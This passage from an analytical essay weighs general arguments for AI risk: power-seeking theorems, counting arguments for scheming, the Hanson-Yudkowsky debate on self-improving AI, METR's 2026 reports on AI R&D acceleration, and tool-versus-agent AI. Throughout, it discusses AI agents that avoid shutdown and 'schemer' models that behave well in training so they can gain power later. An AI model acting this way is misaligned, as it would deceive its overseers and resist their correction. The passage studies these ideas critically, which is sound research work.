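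Another way to reverse the majority is to describe the outcomes differently. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move among but never leave. These states might differ only in which sheep the agent counts. If Dreamland has nine states, the example has twelve outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland for 9/12 of the orderings.

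| What we count | Weights | Share that favours staying on |
|---|---|---|
| Orderings of four outcomes, one of them "off" | Equal | 75% |
| The same 24 orderings | Tenfold for those that favour shutdown | 23% |
| Orderings of twelve outcomes, nine of them in Dreamland | Equal | 25% |
| Orderings of 100 outcomes, one of them "off" | Equal | 99% |

Thorstad presents Dreamland as a dilemma for the theorem's defenders. If most agents would retire there, engineers have an easy fix and the threat isn't lasting. If a sophisticated agent would notice that the dreams are much alike and value them alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to its choice. The second possibility is surely more plausible, and it also affects the original example, where three quarters is the right figure only if the agent's rewards for the library, the workshop and the garden are as independent of one another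 as they are of the reward for being off.

Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about people in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose that someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 ways of shuffling these values, a crime gets the highest value. This doesn't show that the person came close to being a criminal, because people don't get their values by shuffling. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion of shuffles that favor crime, but it wouldn't make anyone more likely to commit one. An AI that can learn values and has had reasonably well-chosen training might be just as unlikely to end up with shuffled ones.

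Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say that, without any other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking. They add that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they worry that this may be hard. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument. I think this is correct, but the theorem is still somewhat useful. It shows that willingness to be shut down is uncommon among bare reward functions of this kind, so anyone who wants it in an AI has to find a way to produce it.

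An earlier model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, has the same gap. In their model, an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe and gives each region a weight. If the region where people live has a low weight, the agent drains its resources. But Thorstad points out that the weights are inputs to the model, and that designers could presumably make this one high. The same mathematics would then imply that the agent moves resources into the human region.

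### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which are rules of action that earn the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues admit that in complicated environments even superhuman trained agents are rarely optimal. A more basic problem is that training a network with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want reward, or value each state as the reward function did. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the network, roughly by strengthening the behaviour that led to high scores.

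Turner came to regard this as a serious flaw. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the explanatory post, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions and could harm readers' intuitions. Turner was criticizing how the theorem applies to real systems, and did not withdraw the proof.

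A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), had already dropped the assumption of optimality. It considers many ways of making decisions, including optimal choice, random choice and choices an agent has learned. It finds that many of these are retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. Retargetability is enough to produce the tendency towards power. This makes the result much more general, but "most" now means most settings, counted equally within each orbit, and the people who choose a real system's settings may strongly favour some over others.

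Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take training into account. They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal, which they represent as a reward function. They then consider the set of all goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Getting the coin and reaching the end are both goals compatible with that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

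Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. The agent can't reach any state from training from there, so shuffling the rewards of the states it can reach makes no difference to how it behaved in training. Every shuffled goal therefore remains in the training-compatible set, and the swapping trick works as before. Suppose the agent could keep returning to any of n states if it stayed on, and cares enough about the future for these returns to matter. Then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown. This minimum is three quarters with three such states, the same share as for the library, the workshop and the garden, and 99% with 99 states.

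To get from this share to a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set. This assumption plays the same role as counting each permutation once. It also implies that if an agent had accepted shutdown in a thousand different training situations, that record would have no bearing on what it did in a new one, as long as the new off state differed from the old ones. This is hard to believe of any system that generalises at all. Krakovna and Kramar list the uniform draw among their simplifying assumptions, along with the lack of any route back to familiar states, and they ask for research on how likely the assumptions are to hold.

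### How much power, and in which situations

Even if a measure favoured keeping options open, we could not conclude from it that a catastrophe would follow. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that certain means, such as money or survival, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those means. The third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people would find more money useful, and most try to get some, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other things.

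The theorem does not establish the strongest claim. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet understand when or why power-seeking would disempower anyone else. Thorstad notes that an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power, in the theorem's sense, when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

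In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose desires are selected at random and who chooses by ordinary expected utility theory. Sia is still biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards preserving her present desires, and towards options that give her more choices later. These biases can conflict, because an action that opens up many later choices also makes the future less predictable. In comments on the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow admits to having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

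Gallow's list is much shorter than the usual one, which includes resources and self-improvement. Thorstad takes it as evidence that deriving dangerous power-seeking requires more than minimal assumptions about what an agent wants. Gallow also suggests that disempowering humanity might not even keep options open, since the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. This seems weak to me, since an AI with total control could presumably let people go on interacting with it. But it does show that we need to define "more options" before we can count them.

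In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is instrumentally convergent, but doubts how much it can predict. In many situations, no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. For example, one job might offer an agent more money and another more influential friends. Which of them helps more depends on the agent's goal, so we can't use convergence to predict which job it will take. Tarsney expects the thesis to be more predictive if agents get the chance to acquire absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the general argument is more informative about situations that nobody wants to test than about everyday behaviour, which is easy to observe.

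### The counting argument for scheming

The dispute about trained networks starts from the worry that training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the researcher Joe Carlsmith examines the reasons for expecting this. The model would have to understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity on which training scores it. Such a model would behave well because training would change it if it misbehaved, and it might lose its goal.

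The strict form of Carlsmith's counting argument starts from the claim that almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming. A model that wants to fill the world with paperclips and a model that wants to prove theorems forever would both earn high rewards by acting helpful for now. A model that isn't scheming needs a much more specific goal to earn the same rewards. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well in training. Other things being equal, we should expect stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of improving a network through many small adjustments, to select a schemer.

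Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, while calling it "not especially principled". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith considers a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. Carlsmith gives a subjective probability of about 25% that much of this model's good behaviour would be scheming.

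Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples but fails on new ones. Networks that generalise have to give fairly specific answers to new examples, while networks that overfit can give almost any answers. The parody concludes that there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect gradient descent to select one.

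Belrose and Pope apply this to an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The network saw only 992 worked examples, which leaves 19,999 possible answers for each of the other 99,999,008 pairs. A function picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the examples would get about one new problem in 19,999 right. The share of these functions that would get even half of them right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet trained networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

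The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of those functions are bad. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better, even though bad solutions are available to them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data while failing on other data, and found such networks close to the ones that ordinary training produces. In one example, gradient descent found a network that classified 98.5% of new examples correctly, although nearby networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%.

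Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we apply it to the six faces of a die, each face has a one-in-six chance, but if we apply it to every angle at which the die could come to rest, the die should often end up balanced on a corner. If we recognise only two possibilities, that something happens or that it doesn't, everything has a 50% chance.

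### Weighing what training favours

The parody defeats the strict argument, since a form of reasoning that predicts universal overfitting can't be trusted to predict universal scheming. But this doesn't show that schemers are rare. A network that overfits does badly on new examples, so we can check that ordinary training avoids overfitting. A schemer would do well on new examples for as long as it thought good behaviour served its plan. The success of neural networks on test data is therefore much better evidence against overfitting than against scheming.

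Defenders of the counting argument answered that they had never meant to count functions equally. In the discussion below the essay, several commenters argue that simpler functions deserve more weight because more settings of a network's parameters produce them. For example, if a program has to fit in 100 bits of memory and a function needs 40 of those bits to have particular values, the other 60 can take any values, so 2⁶⁰ memory settings implement the function. A function that needs 60 particular bits leaves only 40 free, so the simpler function has 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many settings. If we count settings instead of functions, a rule such as ordinary addition can outweigh a huge number of irregular functions that happen to agree with it on the training examples. Counting this way predicts that networks will often generalise, which they do.

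Whether it also predicts scheming is much less clear. One commenter argues that it does, because "pursue whatever goal happens to be stored in the next few bits" is a shorter instruction than one that specifies helpfulness, and most goals that could be stored there would be bad. But the same commenter grants that a different weighting would make scheming less likely. Deception takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and the false account it gives, and training may favour networks that reach their answers in fewer steps. The commenter thinks this may matter very little for a powerful AGI, which would already have the abilities that long-term deception needs. But using those abilities in every training episode would still take extra computation, and training might still favour networks that don't use them.

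The chance that training produces a schemer depends on both how many goals would lead to scheming and how likely training is to produce each one, so the count alone can't show that scheming is likely. Suppose 1,000 goals would lead to scheming and one would not. If training is 100 times as likely to produce the harmless goal as each of the others, the chance of a schemer is 1,000/1,100, or 91%. If training is 100,000 times as likely to produce it, the chance is about 1%.

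CoinRun gives some evidence about how likely training is to pick each of the goals that fit its data. According to another commenter, the researchers could stop the agent from running past the coin by placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels. A vast number of strange goals would fit those levels as well as "get the coin" does. If training picked uniformly among the compatible goals, as in Krakovna and Kramar's model, the fix should almost certainly have failed. It worked, presumably because "get the coin" is simpler than the strange alternatives.

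Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right thing to count. They suspect that people who count goals picture an AI with a separate slot for its goal, one that could hold anything without changing the rest of the machinery. In their view, training shapes behaviour, and a "goal" is a label that we attach to a pattern of behaviour afterwards. They describe a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. We might say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But they expect that, if it searched through enough plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the rating program, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever instead of operating. They don't expect a plan to blackmail the hospital. If they are right, a list of possible goals may be a poor guide to what a trained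 system might do.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

More recent discussion has concentrated on where the weights should come from. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the problem to a geometry puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The puzzle has no correct answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and according to the post, the same is true of questions about "a random superintelligence".

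A commenter replies that the choice of method hardly matters, because almost any measure gives friendly goals a tiny share unless we build in specific information that favours them. The author answers that, of all the possible DNA that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would produce one with legs. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because natural selection repeatedly favours legs. The commenter is probably right that a measure has to contain specific information to make friendliness likely. But training supplies such information, as natural selection does, and the disagreement is about how much it supplies and which goals that information favours. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it provides less as the thing counted gets further from how developers actually train AIs.

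Language models make some crude errors look less likely than they once did. Thorstad notes in a 2026 paper that many standard examples of AIs learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving tumours to every living person to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

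This suggests that training on a vast range of human writing strongly favours readings of an instruction that people would recognise over bizarre literal ones. It is weak evidence about what an AI would do, because a model may not do what it says it would in an imaginary situation. It is even weaker evidence about scheming, because a schemer that wanted to stay in use would give the same answer. To tell schemers from other models, researchers need observations that would differ between the two.

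### What a critic can fairly ask for

A claim about "most" AIs can be worth considering even if no one has a complete design. Networks with quite different designs may share a bias towards simple functions, and a general claim can rest on that bias without describing any of them in detail. But a critic can fairly ask what is being counted, what weight each item has, and why the process that produces real AIs should follow those weights. Turner and colleagues answer the first two questions precisely. They count the permutations of a reward function and weight them equally. They offer no evidence that real goals arise this way, and their own caveat about designers is a reason to think they don't.

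A critic can also test the same measure on something that trained networks already do. Giving equal weight to every function that fits the training data fails this test, because it implies that a network trained to add will get nearly every new sum wrong. Giving equal weight to every training-compatible goal does badly on the repaired CoinRun agent. Weighting by simplicity does better in both cases. This gives it some credibility, but the two cases don't settle which notion of simplicity to use for an AI that can plan years ahead.

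The request applies to critics as well. When people objected to how Gallow spread probabilities over Sia's desires, Gallow reasonably asked them which distribution to use instead. Belrose and Pope end by putting the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Showing that one argument for scheming fails can't justify so low a number, because it gives us no reason to expect honesty. They do offer some reasons to expect it. For example, they say that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Researchers can test this claim about what training favours. But neither their 0.1% nor Carlsmith's 25% comes with a measure from which a reader could calculate it.

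## Hanson's demand that abstractions be tested first

Carlsmith's 25% for scheming at least concerns something one could in principle count. Many general arguments about AI instead take a concept that seems to explain part of the past, such as natural selection or economic growth, and apply it to a kind of AI that nobody has seen. The economist Robin Hanson has objected to this since late 2008, when he debated his co-blogger, the AI theorist Yudkowsky, about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to outpace the rest of the world, a scenario known as "foom". Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

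Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

He then described the person who had come closest to trying it. In 1962, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968, his team could show a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about what computers would become, and he had a skilled team and a head start of many years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without taking over anything. Hanson argued that this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights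 as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool's plan is unreasonable, it is reasonable to expect the same from a small team of AIs.

### Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement

Yudkowsky's answer was that Engelbart's tools never improved Engelbart's brain. The argument, which he spread over many posts, goes roughly like this:

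1. Until now, the thing doing the designing has stayed much the same while its products improved. Human researchers have built faster and faster computers with the same brains.
2. An AI that is good at AI research can redesign itself, so the product of the research becomes the researcher.
3. Technology already improves at an accelerating rate with constant brains. If the brains improve too, progress should speed up much more sharply.
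4. The improvements mostly stay inside the AI that made them, because AIs with other designs can't easily use them and human brains can't use them at all.
5. So one AI could pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps too quickly for anyone to react.

To illustrate the third step, suppose that computers double in speed every 18 months while humans design them, and that programs running on the latest computers then take over the design work. The first doubling takes 18 months, but the programs then run twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. If physics allowed this to continue, the times would add up to 36 months, and speed would grow without limit within that period.

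This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each takes twice as much research as the last, the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes 18 months. If each takes three times as much, progress slows, and the second doubling takes 27 months and the third about 40. Hanson pressed this point, saying that people make the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had not seemed to meet such diminishing returns with brains, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson thought this far from sufficient to rule them out.

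Yudkowsky also compared the AI to a pile of uranium, in which each atom that splits may cause others to split. The outcome depends on k, the average number of further splits each one causes. If k is 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 in total and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing, and in plutonium the output can double in a tenth of a second. Adding uranium can push k past 1 without any change in the physics, and Yudkowsky thought extra computing power might do the same for an AI that was already improving itself slowly. He didn't think any mathematics could predict the course of such a takeoff, so he made only qualitative predictions.

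### Near tests and their limits

Hanson stated his rule in a post of 3 December 2008, "Test Near, Apply Far". He wrote that it is very easy to invent new abstractions, and that we should be wary of inventing them just to make sense of distant things. An abstraction should first prove useful nearby, where we know a lot. For example, someone who explains the great voids in the universe with a new kind of matter should try to find or make that matter nearby. Companies often asked Hanson whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but told them to test the markets on topics where many similar forecasts can be checked within a short time.

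Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions that were testable before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule can leave people with nothing useful to say about an unprecedented event, but this limitation doesn't make an untested abstraction any more reliable.

In "Underconstrained Abstractions", posted the next day, Yudkowsky replied that he did check his concepts against history where he could, but that history usually fits more than one concept. For example, Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is consistent with three explanations, in which chips improve with the passage of time, with rapidly growing investment, or with the amount of thinking that researchers do. These explanations lead to completely different predictions about what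 happens when the researchers start to think faster, which is the case at issue.

His other example came from economics. Some models of growth assume that people create new ideas by combining old ones, perhaps three at a time. A hundred ideas would then give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone could explore. But the models use only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people can explore, so a good fit with economic data supports that conclusion but is not evidence about where ideas come from.

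In the comments, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was asking people to trust his own new, unvetted theories, whereas Hanson tried to rely on abstractions that hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking. Yudkowsky asked which vetted abstraction could show how Moore's law would have gone if researchers had been running on computers since 1970. Hanson offered his own paper applying a standard growth model to machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds that think faster than humans. Hanson explained that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour that covers both the number of workers and their speed. Yudkowsky replied that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and Hanson granted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently.

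I think Yudkowsky had the better of this exchange. Economists had vetted the growth model for human workers, but nobody had tested it for artificial ones. Yudkowsky was also right to ask Hanson for a criterion that would apply to both of them. These points weaken the case for Hanson's model, but they don't strengthen the case for self-improvement as an abstraction, and Hanson had a good reason to be suspicious of it. He gave several examples of growth that feeds on itself, few of which become explosive. For instance, cheaper transport allows a more specialised economy, which in turn improves transport.

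Hanson compared the argument to a business plan. A company examines many models of demand for its product and finds that it either loses its million dollars or makes billions. It concludes that the investment is excellent even if the chance of making billions is only one in a thousand. Investors are rightly sceptical, because very few companies grow like that, even if such growth happens in half of the possible models. The mistake resembles the one in the counting arguments about goals.

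Yudkowsky did say what his view ruled out, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". It ruled out a future in which many specialised AIs trade skills and grow richer together, which was how he understood Hanson's position. It also ruled out an AI that its programmers push to the level of a very smart human and beyond, and that keeps improving smoothly without an explosion. His evidence against the trading scenario was the kind of near test Hanson wanted. In 2008, hardly anyone building an AI program bought knowledge from another program and plugged it in, because it was easier to learn everything again from raw data.

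That test now gives a different result, because the field has changed since Yudkowsky checked his claim against it. Developers routinely adapt large networks that somebody else has trained to their own purposes. They mostly copy whole networks or train one on another's output, so this isn't quite the exchange of thoughts between different designs that he had in mind. Still, passing on what an AI has learned is much easier than he expected.

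### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own forecast also depended on a broad abstraction. He divided economic history into growth modes, long periods in which the human economy grows at a fairly steady rate until a new way of life replaces the old one. He estimated that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. He counted three sudden jumps in the growth rate, with the arrival of the first humans, farming and industry.

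The step from hunting to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the step from farming to industry made it about 67 times faster. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson expected rapid change too, and disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about who would share in the growth. Farming and industry had spread more widely than earlier innovations. Hanson thought this was because information leaked more easily between competitors, and he expected the next jump to be worldwide too.

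This is closer to data than anything in Yudkowsky's argument, but it isn't a near test. Three jumps are a very small sample, and nobody can check against nearby cases whether history comes in modes or whether another one is due. Yudkowsky thought that farming didn't belong on the list because it was too small an innovation to compare with the arrival of human brains, and the pattern looks quite different without it.

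Hanson's later essay *Vet Abstractions* explains what vetting involves. It can mean looking for examples and checking whether an abstract claim is true of them, or starting from examples and seeing which abstractions fit. It can also mean changing details that shouldn't affect a claim and checking whether the claim still holds, or checking whether two abstractions that cover the same cases lead to the same conclusions. Hanson says that there is no general method and that each academic field teaches its own. He exempts mathematics because its inferences are precise and reliable enough that leaving out details does little harm.

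Hanson writes that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is their failure to vet abstractions. He thinks educated people trust abstractions too much because they gain more status by using them fluently than by noticing when they fail. A commenter on the essay points out that respected scholars in medicine and physics vetted one another's ideas for centuries and got almost everything wrong, until they had experiments and proofs to check them against. This seems right, and it means that what people can check an abstraction against matters more than how many people have examined it. The exemption for mathematics also needs care, because the proof about Dr. Ingenia showed that precise inferences can still be about the wrong class of things.

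In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson applied well-tested regularities to AI. He said that innovation mostly consists of many small steps and that the excitement about AI resembled earlier booms. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He also thought that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, so most work on AI risk should wait. Seven years later, the forecast looks far too slow. The regularities may well be true, but many small steps can happen quickly, and past booms set no limit on how far this one would go.

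### A correct argument about the wrong subject

AI advanced in a way that neither of them had emphasised. From about 2012, researchers made large gains by training neural networks on more data with more computing power. The researchers only partly understood why the networks worked, and the networks didn't redesign themselves. In 2008, one of the futures Yudkowsky had allowed for was similar: an AI that performs many tasks well on a huge amount of hardware and improves because researchers keep working on it. He considered this less likely than the alternatives and said it would count against him to some degree.

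In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed the matter with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in one of a series of published conversations. Ngo suggested that powerful abstractions such as self-improvement become messier when they meet the real world. Yudkowsky disagreed. He said that he had looked for the most powerful argument against Hanson and missed a more boring one, that AI could improve rapidly just by getting bigger. He described this as making "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter", which he considered a different mistake from getting the argument itself wrong. He compared himself to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers, even though its ideas about serving those users may have been sound.

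Ngo replied that the argument had an unstated premise, "and also nothing else will break this abstraction or render it much less relevant", and that with this premise included, the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky answered "Sure" and added that people should learn to say such things out loud.

Anyone who uses a general argument to make a forecast needs the premise that the argument's subject will matter, and a great many general arguments omit it. Even a forecast based on Carnot's limit needs this premise. If every power station switched to fuel cells, the limit would still be true of heat engines, but it would no longer determine how efficient power stations can be. We can see whether a power station burns fuel to drive an engine, but with future AI we have to guess which subject will matter. Someone who is 90% sure of an argument, and thinks there is a 40% chance that it will stay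 relevant, can put only 36% on the forecast it supports, unless the same result could come about in other ways.

Refining the argument won't establish this premise, because the premise concerns everything the argument leaves out. Ngo therefore thought that the prospect of a surprising revolution in AI should lower our confidence, even if we can't say what the revolution will be. Yudkowsky asked why we should expect the surprise to affect that particular part of his view. Both have a point, because an unknown surprise makes any one route to an outcome less certain but doesn't necessarily make the outcome less likely. Deep learning, for example, weakened the case that powerful AI would require self-improvement, but it also brought powerful AI much sooner than Hanson expected.

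Yudkowsky also said that he had only ever described self-improvement as a way for an already capable AI to go much further, not as the way AI would first reach human level. His 2008 posts only partly support this. They place the fastest phase after an AI can do AI theory, but the scenario he called the major nightmare begins with a mind less intelligent than its programmers, which improves itself to the level of a very smart human. Deep learning superseded that part of the scenario, while the part about what happens afterwards was still untested in 2021.

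### What METR found in November 2026

We can now test some of it nearby, because AI companies use AI in their own research. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic looking at internal data and interviewing staff. Their findings appeared on 5 November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

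METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An index that combines scores on many tests had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to passages quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought that most of the acceleration probably came from the use of AI. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times during the work.

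METR also listed reasons for caution, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is very uncertain. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

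So AI is speeding up AI research, as the second step of Yudkowsky's argument requires, but a doubled pace alone can't settle whether the loop will sustain itself. A crude model shows why. Suppose that each unit of progress leads, through better AI tools, to a further k units. If k is below 1, the total is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k). A doubled pace then corresponds to a k of 0.5, and at that k the feedback dies out. Even a tenfold speed-up needs a k of only 0.9. But a k that is rising and will soon pass 1 would also produce a doubled pace on the way.

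*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. They also count against the view that labour is useless without more computing power for experiments, since Anthropic doubled its pace without faster growth in compute. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version of that view. He now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner, but is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

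People were still doing much of the work. METR heard that AI mainly assisted Anthropic's researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of research tasks its agents could finish alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI defines recursive self-improvement as AI accelerating the development of future AI. By that definition it has already begun, but Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a loop in which each gain makes the next one come faster.

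On 20 November, METR published a second study, this time of publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR grades each task by how long people take to finish it. On its original set of tasks, the length that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new study added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse at work that called for judgement than at coding. METR's staff scored new AI evaluations that the models had designed and found none of them useful.

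Inside OpenAI, agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, though their success rate had doubled in seven months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is growing. This objection is similar to Hanson's but is based on data. It applies most strongly to the parts of research that are hardest to score, such as choosing what to work on, and an AI that is poor at these would still depend on people to keep the research loop going.

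Outsiders can't properly vet METR's conclusions about Anthropic because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

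That explanation is relevant to the step METR didn't study in Yudkowsky's argument, the claim that improvements stay with the AI that made them. If rivals could use Anthropic's methods as soon as they read about them, the designs are similar enough for improvements to spread, as Hanson expected. Whether they spread depends partly on how well companies keep secrets, and UberTool planned to keep its main improvements to itself.

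## Whether the argument secretly assumes one kind of machine

Critics other than Hanson have objected that the general arguments for AI risk are worded as if they covered every advanced AI but hold for only one design, so people could avoid the danger by building something else. A defender can reply that the alternative has the same problem, or can concede the point but argue that somebody will build the dangerous kind anyway.

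### A route planner that never drives

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) expected an AGI to maximise some measure of value, with disastrous results unless people had designed the measure very carefully. Karnofsky objected that the institute had assumed an AGI would be an agent, a system that acts in the world to reach a goal, when it could instead be a tool, like Google Maps.

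Google Maps scores many possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and tricking people into taking it would serve no goal of the program. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then performs that action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.

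Karnofsky found that Omohundro's definition of an AI assumed one kind of machine. Omohundro had written about systems "of any design", but defined an AI as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. A program that only displays routes doesn't meet that definition, however clever it is.

He also complained that the institute's arguments were too vague to rebut. His own proposal was less vague, because he had already sketched a program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who defended the institute's work. Put into words, the program does the following:

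1. Work out from the user's request what would count as a good outcome.
2. For every possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each predicted outcome and keep the best action found so far.
4. Report the best action, in a form that the user can explore.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which part of the program was worrying. Tallinn chose prediction, arguing that a predictor that powerful would be dangerous to have around because anyone could turn it into an agent by adding a trivial program. That program might repeatedly query the predictor to find which data, if sent over the internet, would reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send that data.

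Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add. He was more worried about an owner using the tool to take over the world, and he didn't think research on giving AIs good goals would help with that.

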